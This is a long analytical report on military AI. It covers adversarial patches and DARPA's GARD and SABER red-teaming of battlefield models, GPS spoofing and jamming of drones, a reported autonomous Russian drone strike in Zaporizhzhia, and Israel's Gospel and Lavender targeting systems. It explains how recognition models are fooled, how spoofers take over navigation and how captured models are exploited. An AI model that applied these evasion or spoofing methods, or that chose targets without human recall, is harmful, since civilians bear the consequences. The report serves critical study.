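The tests support the objection for a single patch against an unfamiliar drone at long range. The threat still matters because an army can try many cheap patterns and keep the ones that work. If many drones carry the same model, a successful pattern will work against all of them until someone retrains the model. Nearly all of these tests were attempts to hide something. Making a bus look like a tank would be more dangerous for civilians, and there is much less evidence from physical tests on how hard that would be.

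### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because most defences worked only against the attacks they were designed to stop. Researchers from companies and universities, including IBM, Google and the University of Chicago, produced a system for testing defences, a dataset of physical patches photographed in real scenes and a free software toolbox. DARPA's *GARD* page lists these among the programme's results. TNO took its main patch from the toolbox, so the programme has also made research on attacks easier.

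Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, illustrated the military concern with a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), he said that the GARD programme had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. GARD was then winding down after a final budget request of $10 million. Turek's statement is evidence that the Pentagon had better tools than before, but not that any weapon in service used them.

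A year later, DARPA's *SABER* page, which introduces a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, said that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. It concluded that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This only partly supports the sceptics, because the weapons have not been seriously tested either.

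SABER is meant to provide that test. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants a permanent team to attack the Pentagon's own AI systems, much as the Pentagon's test teams already attack its conventional software. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month series of exercises with autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), the defence company BAE Systems received $3.9 million to develop physical attacks, attacks on AI models, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare, which the attackers may combine.

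The objection that attackers lack access to the recognition model is weaker if they combine methods. An intruder who stole a copy of the model could design a patch for it, and jamming could keep an operator from noticing the drone's mistake. Laboratory tests of a patch alone would not show either effect.

SABER appears to have published no exercise results so far. The American software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests. Work could therefore continue until 2028.

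## The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target. The drone apparently had no radio link. Designers remove the link from an attack drone because an enemy can jam it, but then nobody can call the drone back.

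### Jamming, takeover and spoofing

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends back steering commands. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 20 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it. The jamming reaches the drone 20² = 400 times as strong as the commands, so the receiver can no longer pick them out. The jamming grows stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches its target, which is when the pilot most needs to steer.

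Taking over a drone by radio is harder, because the attacker has to send commands that the drone accepts as coming from its pilot. Good encryption prevents this unless the attacker has the key, but it doesn't prevent jamming.

Spoofing usually targets navigation. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. Each signal carries the time it left the satellite. A receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite, and needs at least four satellites to calculate its position. An error of one millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres. A careful spoofer first copies the real signals with the correct timing, then raises the power until the receiver follows the copies. The spoofer then shifts the timing gradually, so the receiver reports a false position without losing its signal.

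### Iran's capture of an RQ-170 in 2011

In December 2011, Iranian television showed a nearly intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down. An Iranian engineer claimed to the Christian Science Monitor that they had jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

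The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone during a mission over the west of the country. American officials blamed a technical fault and denied that Iran had brought the drone down. President Barack Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

Neither side has published flight data that would show what happened. The intact airframe is consistent with a guided landing, but an aircraft that lost power and came down gently might look similar. Spoofing a military drone is also difficult, because military GPS receivers can use an encrypted signal that an outsider cannot forge. Iran would have had to make the receiver fall back on the civilian signal, or record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Drones of this class also normally carry motion sensors, which can reveal a sudden jump in the GPS position but are worse at revealing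 a slow drift.

The two accounts agree that the American operators lost control of the drone. After that, its path depended on how it had been programmed to react and on any false signals it received.

### The University of Texas test in 2012

Six months later, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas showed that spoofing can work against a drone in flight. They used a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico, with a transmitter several hundred metres away. While the drone hovered, they altered their false GPS signals to make it calculate that it was rising. The autopilot then descended, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to stop the drone hitting the ground.

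The test makes Iran's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The helicopter relied on unencrypted civilian GPS, and making it descend is much easier than landing a stealth aircraft at a chosen place. The test also supports keeping a radio link, since the safety pilot used one to save the helicopter.

Even without a link to a pilot, a drone that depends on GPS can still be spoofed. One solution is for the drone to compare its camera's picture with stored images of the ground. If the road junction below matches an image taken 80 metres east of the drone's estimated position, the computer moves the estimate 80 metres east and repeats the comparison a moment later. Jamming and spoofing do not affect this method, but fog, snow or darkness can spoil it.

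### Other ways to resist jamming

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russia removed the communications link from its V2U attack drone. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They could fly low without GPS, using a laser altimeter and stored terrain data.

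The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a cheaper Russian design made of foam and plywood. The first version reportedly cost around $300, and Russia launched about 2,200 of a later version in September 2025 alone. CSIS describes the usual Molniya as less independent than the V2U. The pilot locks on to a target on the screen, and simple image software then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a contrasting shape without classifying it as, for example, a tank or a truck.

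A drone can also avoid jamming by unrolling a fibre-optic cable behind it that carries the video and commands. The cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly, but the pilot stays in control.

| Method of control | Can jamming block the pilot's commands? | Can an enemy take over by radio? | Can the crew call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, all the way | Yes | Possibly | Yes, while the link works |
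| Radio, then homing on a target the pilot has chosen | Yes, but the attack continues after lock-on | Possibly | Yes, while the link works |
| Fibre-optic cable | No | No | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| No link | There are none to block | No | No |

Resistance to jamming therefore doesn't fully explain why a designer would let software choose the target. Removing the link also reduces the number of pilots needed, since one crew can launch several drones in a row without steering any of them. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, because there is no video signal for defenders to pick up.

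### What happened on 6 July

The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said that day that Russia had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026). The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian air defenders detected no radio signals from any of the drones.

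Investigators believe that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to search for objects it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks, and dive at one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Bubynets tried to run as the drone came towards her and died after reaching hospital.

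Reports from the day differ in several details. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) put the strike in the evening and reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) gave the same totals but quoted Fedorov as attributing the deaths to a morning attack. Both reports said the drone hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, but according to the later investigation it hit a nearby building. The third victim presumably died of his wounds afterwards.

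These differences don't cast much doubt on the deaths, since early reports of air raids are often confused. They matter more for identifying the drone. The Ukrainian site Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported that defenders had stopped 58 drones over the city that day, including large Shaheds, small piloted drones and Molniyas. With so many different drones in the air, the claim that this one had no pilot depends on investigators having matched the wreckage to the right explosion.

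### The evidence that software chose the target

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to new Russian weapons, but its specialists are also the people who can reach the wreckage. The New York Times checked part of their account. Its reporters saw two Molniyas that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras.

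| Evidence | Who supplied it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs | The computer might only navigate |
| No antenna for a pilot | Ukrainian investigators | The drone might fly to fixed coordinates |
| No radio signals from the group | Ukrainian air defence | The same |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian investigators, from unencrypted memory | They show how it navigated, not how it chose a target |
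| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian investigators, from the same memory | Whether the software used the list on this flight |

The computer alone is weak evidence of autonomous targeting. Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, and it is powerful enough for many tasks. The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio but not a route set before launch, as Rzeczpospolita points out. Russia could have programmed the drone to fly to the coordinates of the propane tanks, as armies have long done with cruise missiles.

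The list of target categories makes autonomous selection likely. An object-detection model normally comes with a list of the categories it can recognise, which an investigator with access to the files could read without reconstructing the whole program. A drone with no pilot has little use for a propane tank detector unless it helps the drone aim. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, concluded that the developers had trained the system in a virtual environment to follow particular objects. But the investigators do not appear to have published the code, so outsiders have to rely on their description of it.

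The evidence is also stronger for this type of drone than for the one that killed people. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article, but it also relays Ukrainian officials' statement that the drone's computer was unencrypted and that experts had read it. Tom's Hardware also mentions modules from this attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) refers only to computers from other Russian drones. Even if investigators recovered the right computer, the drone crashed before it reached its target, so its flight path can't show whether the software had already picked out a tank. A flight log with the time and position of each detection could show this, if the computer kept one.

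CSIS cites an earlier incident as evidence of autonomy, but that evidence has a similar weakness. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The V2Us recovered in the following two months still contained modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

The reports of the investigation include no Russian response to it. A week before the strike, the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told military correspondents that Russian drones used AI to navigate and to lock on to targets automatically, according to *Белоусов* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости. His statement neither confirms nor contradicts the Ukrainian account, because "locking on" could mean following a target that a pilot has already chosen.

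### How autonomous, and the first of what

The label "fully autonomous" is debatable because, if the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station. One could argue that the drone was only semi-autonomous under the American directive, because the station was the target and the propane tank an aim point within it. That argument would be stronger if the operators had seen the station and its tanks when they launched the drone. Instead, they apparently gave it a location and a kind of object to look for, and the software had to find one on arrival. This is closer to the directive's description of an autonomous weapon, though the search area was very small.

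The drone does not meet the stricter definition in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, because people had programmed its route. No drone in service meets that definition, yet CSIS's report on Russia concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U. The two publications differ at least partly because *Defining Autonomy* uses a stricter standard.

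Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would hold only if the findings proved correct. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) makes the much broader claim that these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The V2U had been in combat since February 2025 and could already have killed soldiers without anyone establishing how it had found them. CSIS had also mentioned earlier civilian casualties from the V2U, although "casualties" can mean wounded people.

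### The crash and the choice of a petrol station

The people under the wall were harmed both by the decision to send a bomb to a petrol station in a city and by the drone hitting a building on the way. Only the collision was a malfunction, assuming Ukrainian defences did not push the drone off course, and nobody has reported that they did.

The cause of the crash is not public, but the way such a drone navigates suggests that it may not have detected the building's height in time. An overhead image shows where an apartment block stands but not how tall it is. A downward-pointing altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, so it would register the roof only once the drone was over it. At 25 metres per second, a drone that first detects a wall 50 metres ahead has two seconds to climb over it. A pilot watching the video would probably have seen the building sooner, although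 pilots also crash drones into buildings.

The target recognition model may have worked as its developers intended. There is no sign that it misidentified a civilian as a soldier or a house as a fuel depot. If propane tanks were on its list of targets, somebody had put them there. Local officials told the New York Times that the Russian tests also targeted petrol stations and fuel pumps.

A drone that flew over the building and hit the propane tanks might have killed more people, because staff and customers would have been close to the tanks and burning propane can spread damage well beyond the warhead's explosion. Three days later, another drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killed one person and set the station and several cars on fire, according to RegioNews' *Росіяни атакували дроном АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). RegioNews didn't report whether a pilot steered that drone.

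Under the laws of war, a petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. The reports mention no military use of this station. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the day's attacks for intentional killing and breaches of the laws of war. A prosecutor could investigate who chose the station without proving what the software did at the end of the flight.

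Autonomy may still have made the attack easier to carry out. It let the operators send a group of drones at once without a pilot for each, and jamming could not turn the drones away. It also meant that nobody had to watch the people at the station on a screen. Seeing them might have stopped some pilots, but Russian pilots have also attacked civilians they could see.

Supporters of military AI argue that a drone, unlike an artillery shell, can reassess a target until just before impact. The drone's camera can protect people this way only if its software has a rule for breaking off the attack. For example, a model could look for people as well as tanks, and the software could break off the attack if it counted more than a set number of people. The published descriptions of the Molniya mention no such rule.

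### What it means to give up recall

A radio link protects civilians only if the crew would use it to spare them. The operators had chosen to attack a petrol station during the day, so they might not have stopped even if they had seen customers there. The three deaths are therefore poor evidence of the harm caused by losing the ability to recall a weapon. That harm is clearer when an army wants to avoid hitting the wrong targets.

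Suppose such an army sends a drone to a fuel depot 15 kilometres away at 90 kilometres per hour, a ten-minute flight. Six minutes into the flight, an observer sees a bus full of evacuees stop beside the depot. The crew can call off the attack in the remaining four minutes only if its link to the drone works. The same applies if a ceasefire begins or if someone notices that the crew entered the wrong coordinates.

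Sending drones in groups adds to the problem. If six arrive one minute apart and the first hits the wrong building, a crew with a link could stop the other five. If all six arrive within a few seconds, nobody could react in time, even with a link. If the first drone destroys the only tank, the others may attack whatever else scores above their threshold.

Designers could keep some ability to recall a drone without making it easy to take over by fitting a small receiver that accepts only an abort command and transmits nothing. The crew would sign the command with a secret digital key. The drone would carry a second key that can check the signature but not produce one, so an enemy who captured the drone could not forge the command. The enemy could still jam the receiver near the target, so the crew could rely on it only earlier in the flight. In the example above, that might still have been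 enough. The receiver would add some cost and weight, and a mistake in its software could let an intruder in.

Limits on area and time set before launch are a cheaper safeguard, though operators can't adjust them to new information after launch. The software could also send the drone into an empty field if it found no target. The Russian operators apparently limited this drone's search to one petrol station, but that didn't control where it might crash.

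Defenders can't stop a drone that has no link by disrupting the link, which is a cheap and reusable defence. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and set plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets are a simple evasion attack and may work, as covering part of a roof did in the decal tests, but there are no published results from Zaporizhzhia. They would not have prevented the deaths on 6 July, because the drone crashed before reaching the tanks.

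### What a captured drone gives away

Iran obtained an airframe in 2011 and displayed what it called a copy in 2014, though a similar shape doesn't prove similar performance. Copying an aircraft takes years, whereas someone with access to an unencrypted computer can copy the model on it exactly in minutes.

The people who found the drone in Zaporizhzhia worked out where it was meant to fly from the stored terrain images, and what it was meant to attack from the list of categories. They could also run the model on thousands of their own photographs to learn which propane tanks it recognises, from what angles and with what scores, and what it mistakes for a tank. They could then test sheets, paint or printed patterns on the model itself instead of guessing whether they work.

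A captured model is also evidence. A category labelled "propane tank" suggests that somebody decided in advance to attack civilian fuel supplies, which would be hard to present afterwards as a recognition error. Investigators may be able to trace the hardware too. The Insider reports that markings on the Jetson Orin from the Russian cruise missile dated it to March 2025, after Western countries imposed sweeping export restrictions. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and can't track them once they are resold. The cheapest module cost $249, nearly as much as an entire early Molniya.

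An army that sends its model across the front in an expendable drone should expect the enemy to recover a copy. If each drone independently has a 2% chance of landing intact enough for the enemy to read the model, the chance that the enemy recovers at least one copy after 100 launches is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 2% is an illustration, but Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and at least two of the drones failed to explode.

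Encryption would make the finder's work harder, but a drone without a link to its operators has to carry the key it needs to run its own software. A laboratory with enough time may be able to extract a key stored on the computer. The crew could instead load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. This would protect the model in most crashes, though perhaps not if the drone lands softly with its battery still connected. If the drone has a link, its operators can also order it to erase itself.

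Nobody has explained publicly why the Russian modules had no encryption. The developers may have left it out to save time during tests or because they expected the warhead to destroy the computer. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, expects the Russians to look for mistakes in the system and correct them. Each new version of the model would make a captured copy less useful. But a drone that transmits nothing sends no video back, so to find out why one hit a wall, its developers would need another drone watching, a spy, or pictures that Ukrainians had published.

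## Target lists in Gaza: mass surveillance data and adjustable thresholds

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to propose buildings and people in Gaza as targets. Officers approved the strikes, so the programs were decision-support systems. By the ceasefire in late November, Israel had killed about 14,800 Palestinians, according to the authorities in Gaza. How much the software contributed to those deaths depends partly on how carefully officers checked its proposals. The military and some of its own intelligence officers give opposite accounts of those checks.

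The first detailed accounts came from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war. None of these sources is named. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the Lavender accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not separate confirmation.

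### Gospel for buildings, Lavender for people

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines large amounts of intelligence and recommends physical targets, such as tunnels, high-rise buildings and the family homes of suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the new system produced 100 a day during the war of 2021. His comparison overstates the software's contribution, because hundreds of soldiers worked in the same targeting division and the higher figure comes from an 11-day war.

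Still, the pace of attacks rose from about 136 targets a day in 2021 to about 430 a day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, when the military attacked 15,000 targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets of military value at 100 to 200 attacks a day. Gospel may help explain why that did not happen in 2023, but so may the military's decision to attack the homes of junior fighters.

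According to +972 Magazine, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers choose the threshold above which a person becomes a potential target. Three people familiar with the systems also described such scores to the Washington Post, according to The Jerusalem Post, and said the estimates fed into Gospel, which analysts could query. Some of these three people may already have spoken to +972.

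Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked phones and alerted officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses such a tool. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, also mentions Fire Factory, a system for planning airstrikes quickly, which the military first used in combat in 2021.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. The table sets the main claims beside the IDF's replies, which come from a public explanation (IDF, 2024) and its response to the Guardian.

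| What sources told +972 | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|
| Gospel generates targets almost automatically | Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate and cannot be the only basis for a target |
| Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and the military has no AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
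| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people for possible attack | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack |
| Officers relied on it knowing that about 10% of its names were wrong | Staff regularly update and verify the data, and the tools reduce errors |
| One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
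| Rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter | Commanders weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike |

The first two replies are hard to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. In November 2023, its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" in a lecture. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, although people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another program with the same underlying technology. Lavender itself could still be only a database if a separate program calculates the scores, but then the dispute would be about little more than which program is called Lavender.

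### Why scoring a few people takes data on everyone

The lecture described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the model labelled records of people they believe to be fighters and unlabelled records of the general population. The model finds characteristics that are more common in the first group and gives a high score to anyone in the second group who shares enough of them. Reported characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

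A characteristic helps identify fighters only if it is more common among them than among other people. Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters, so the odds that a random adult is a fighter are 1 to 49. Suppose also that half of fighters and 5% of other adults are in a chat group with a known militant. Membership is ten times as common among fighters, so it raises the odds to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. If 60% of fighters and 20% of others have recently changed phones, a phone change triples a group member's odds to 30 to 49, or about 38%, assuming the two clues are independent.

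To work out the 5% or the 20%, an army has to know how people it doesn't suspect behave. It also needs their records because it can't find an unknown fighter through his contacts unless it was already recording those contacts.

War can make these clues useless. People lose phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes. If 60% of civilians have changed phones as well, the change no longer distinguishes anyone and the probability should fall back to 17%. A model that still used the peacetime figures would keep giving 38%. This problem is called distribution shift, and it was extreme in Gaza. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so a new address was little reason for suspicion. Nobody has reported whether the military corrected its scores for this.

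The labelled examples may have been poor too. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war. The known fighters in the training data were therefore presumably more senior or more visible than the people Lavender had to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team counted employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Training a model on civil defence workers' phone records will tend to make it flag other civil defence workers.

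Human Rights Watch argues that the method relies largely on guesswork, because nobody has confirmed the status of most people in the data. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an unchecked score as evidence against a particular person, but it goes too far as a criticism of the method, since an army can measure the errors by thoroughly investigating a random sample of names.

The military also used population data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to see which blocks people had left. But Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, and a family may appear to have left when its phones have only run out of power. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found apparently related data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

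### The call archive and Microsoft's withdrawal

Unit 8200 used to store the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive then grew to cover millions of people. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* says the project's goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Earlier in 2021, Sariel had published a book under a pen name, recommending a "target machine" that would use as much information about people as possible.

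Leaked documents mention 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. A million two-minute calls at ordinary telephone quality (8,000 bytes per second) take up about 0.96 terabytes. At the reported goal of a million calls an hour, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 500 days of calls. The goal and the volume are at least compatible, though it is unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200.

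Three sources from the unit told the Guardian that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes, according to extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder reports that officers could also cross-reference transcribed and translated calls with the targeting systems. These accounts are stronger evidence that the calls were used to prepare strikes than that they affected Lavender's scores.

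In May 2025, Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

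The decision probably did the unit little harm. The unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to further extracts from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reported that Israeli officials said the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data.

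The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. An outside review by the law firm Covington & Burling then confirmed the findings of September 2025, and Microsoft promised stricter checks on contracts with security agencies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Neither the company nor the law firm looked at the stored data, because Microsoft says customer privacy forbids it, so their reviews cannot show whether the calls led to airstrikes.

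### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian in March 2025, reports that Unit 8200 was also training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, including calls that contained no intelligence. Three security sources confirmed the project, and one put the training data at 100 billion words. An officer who said he led the project had described it publicly in a lecture the year before.

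The unit needed its own model because existing ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which rarely appear in writing online. A call in which someone says he is waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but it is useful for training a model on everyday speech. An army that trains a language model therefore has another reason to keep the conversations of people it does not suspect.

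Officers could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, instead of searching thousands of transcripts. The model could also falsely report a meeting, as the chatbot in the Chinese ship case produced a false cargo. It was still in training in late 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the military had started using it. There appears to be no public evidence since then that it has chosen a target for an airstrike. The military said only that professionals rigorously supervise its tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

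Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank. Sources said the models searched intercepted material for people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. One source said that a division commander sometimes just wanted 100 arrests a month. In that case, how suspicious someone has to look depends on how many arrests the commander wants.

### The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds

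Four of +972's sources gave the figure of 37,000, which counts names on Lavender's list, not people killed or attacked. B. described it as a peak and said that the total changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure is larger than Israel's estimate, reported by +972 in 2023, of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If that estimate was right, at least 7,000 of the people listed, or 19%, were not Hamas members. Some of them could have belonged to Islamic Jihad, which the estimate leaves out, so the gap doesn't prove that the error rate was above 10%. It does suggest that the list reached well beyond confirmed Hamas fighters.

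The 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. For a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000 names, roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people would then be wrongly listed.

The check had bigger problems than sampling error. A person could be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police. The result applied only to the threshold then in use, and +972 doesn't mention a new sample after officers changed it. The check also covered only the names, not the later step of finding each person. If 90% of names were right and the tracked phone was still with its owner in 90% of those cases, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a correctly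 identified person. The second 90% is hypothetical, but B. said the most common mistake was attacking a man who had received a target's phone, such as a son or older brother.

The 20 seconds are B.'s estimate of how long he spent on each name. Nobody has published measurements. He used the time to listen and check whether the voice on the phone was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This could reveal that a fighter's wife had his phone, but not that his brother had it. After this check, B. said, permission to attack still depended on an assessment of civilian harm.

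The 20-second figure is rough, but reviews that short would let a military use such a long list. At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, a hundred officers working eight hours a day would need more than six weeks.

Accounts differ on how long this went on. According to +972, the permission to accept Lavender's results without further checks came about two weeks into the war. But one source, E., said mass strikes on junior fighters lasted only the first week or two, and another described permissive rules that applied for most of his service. By April 2024, sources said, the military had stopped producing large numbers of junior fighters as targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

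### How a longer list becomes a worse one

Suppose again that 20,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters. At its first threshold, a system flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000. Officers then lower the threshold, and the system flags 95% of the fighters and 3% of the others.

| | First threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 18,000 | 19,000 |
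| Civilians on the list | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Total names | 27,800 | 48,400 |
| Share who are civilians | 35% | 61% |

The change adds 20,600 names, and 19,600 of them (95%) are civilians. The share is so high because most of the fighters were already on the list, while a huge number of civilians were not.

Even the first list contains a larger share of civilians than an error rate of 1% suggests, because fighters are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriot crews in 2003. To list 18,000 fighters with only 10% of the names wrong, the system could wrongly flag no more than 2,000 civilians, or about one in 490. The same system would do much better where fighters are common. Among 1,000 people at a military camp, half of them fighters, it would flag 450 fighters and 5 civilians at the first threshold. An army that tests its software on people it already suspects could therefore badly overestimate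 the software's accuracy on a whole population.

The numbers in the example are invented, but several sources described officers lowering the threshold. B. said that on days when they ran out of people with high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more targets. When the definition of an operative was broader, he said, the system flagged civil defence staff and police officers. Another source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

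Officers could lower the threshold, track more of the people on the list or approve names faster without retraining or otherwise changing the model. Attacks would become more numerous and, if the threshold fell, less accurate. A rising number of targets is therefore poor evidence that targeting software has improved. Making the model more accurate could even lead to more civilians being listed, if officers used the improvement as a reason to lower the threshold.

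### Whether analysts really checked the names

The IDF's main defence is that software only directs an analyst's attention. Under its procedures, the analyst looks at the evidence behind a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering the law and the expected harm to civilians. If people followed these steps carefully, they would reject the 29,400 civilians in the example as targets, and a low threshold would mostly waste their time.

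The procedures are evidence of what the military requires, and the officers who spoke to +972 described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules under pressure. But the officers also said the army had approved the shortcut, which the military denies. Their testimony is more specific than the denial, and some of it was against their own interest because they admitted taking part. Still, they are a handful of people and may not have known how other units worked.

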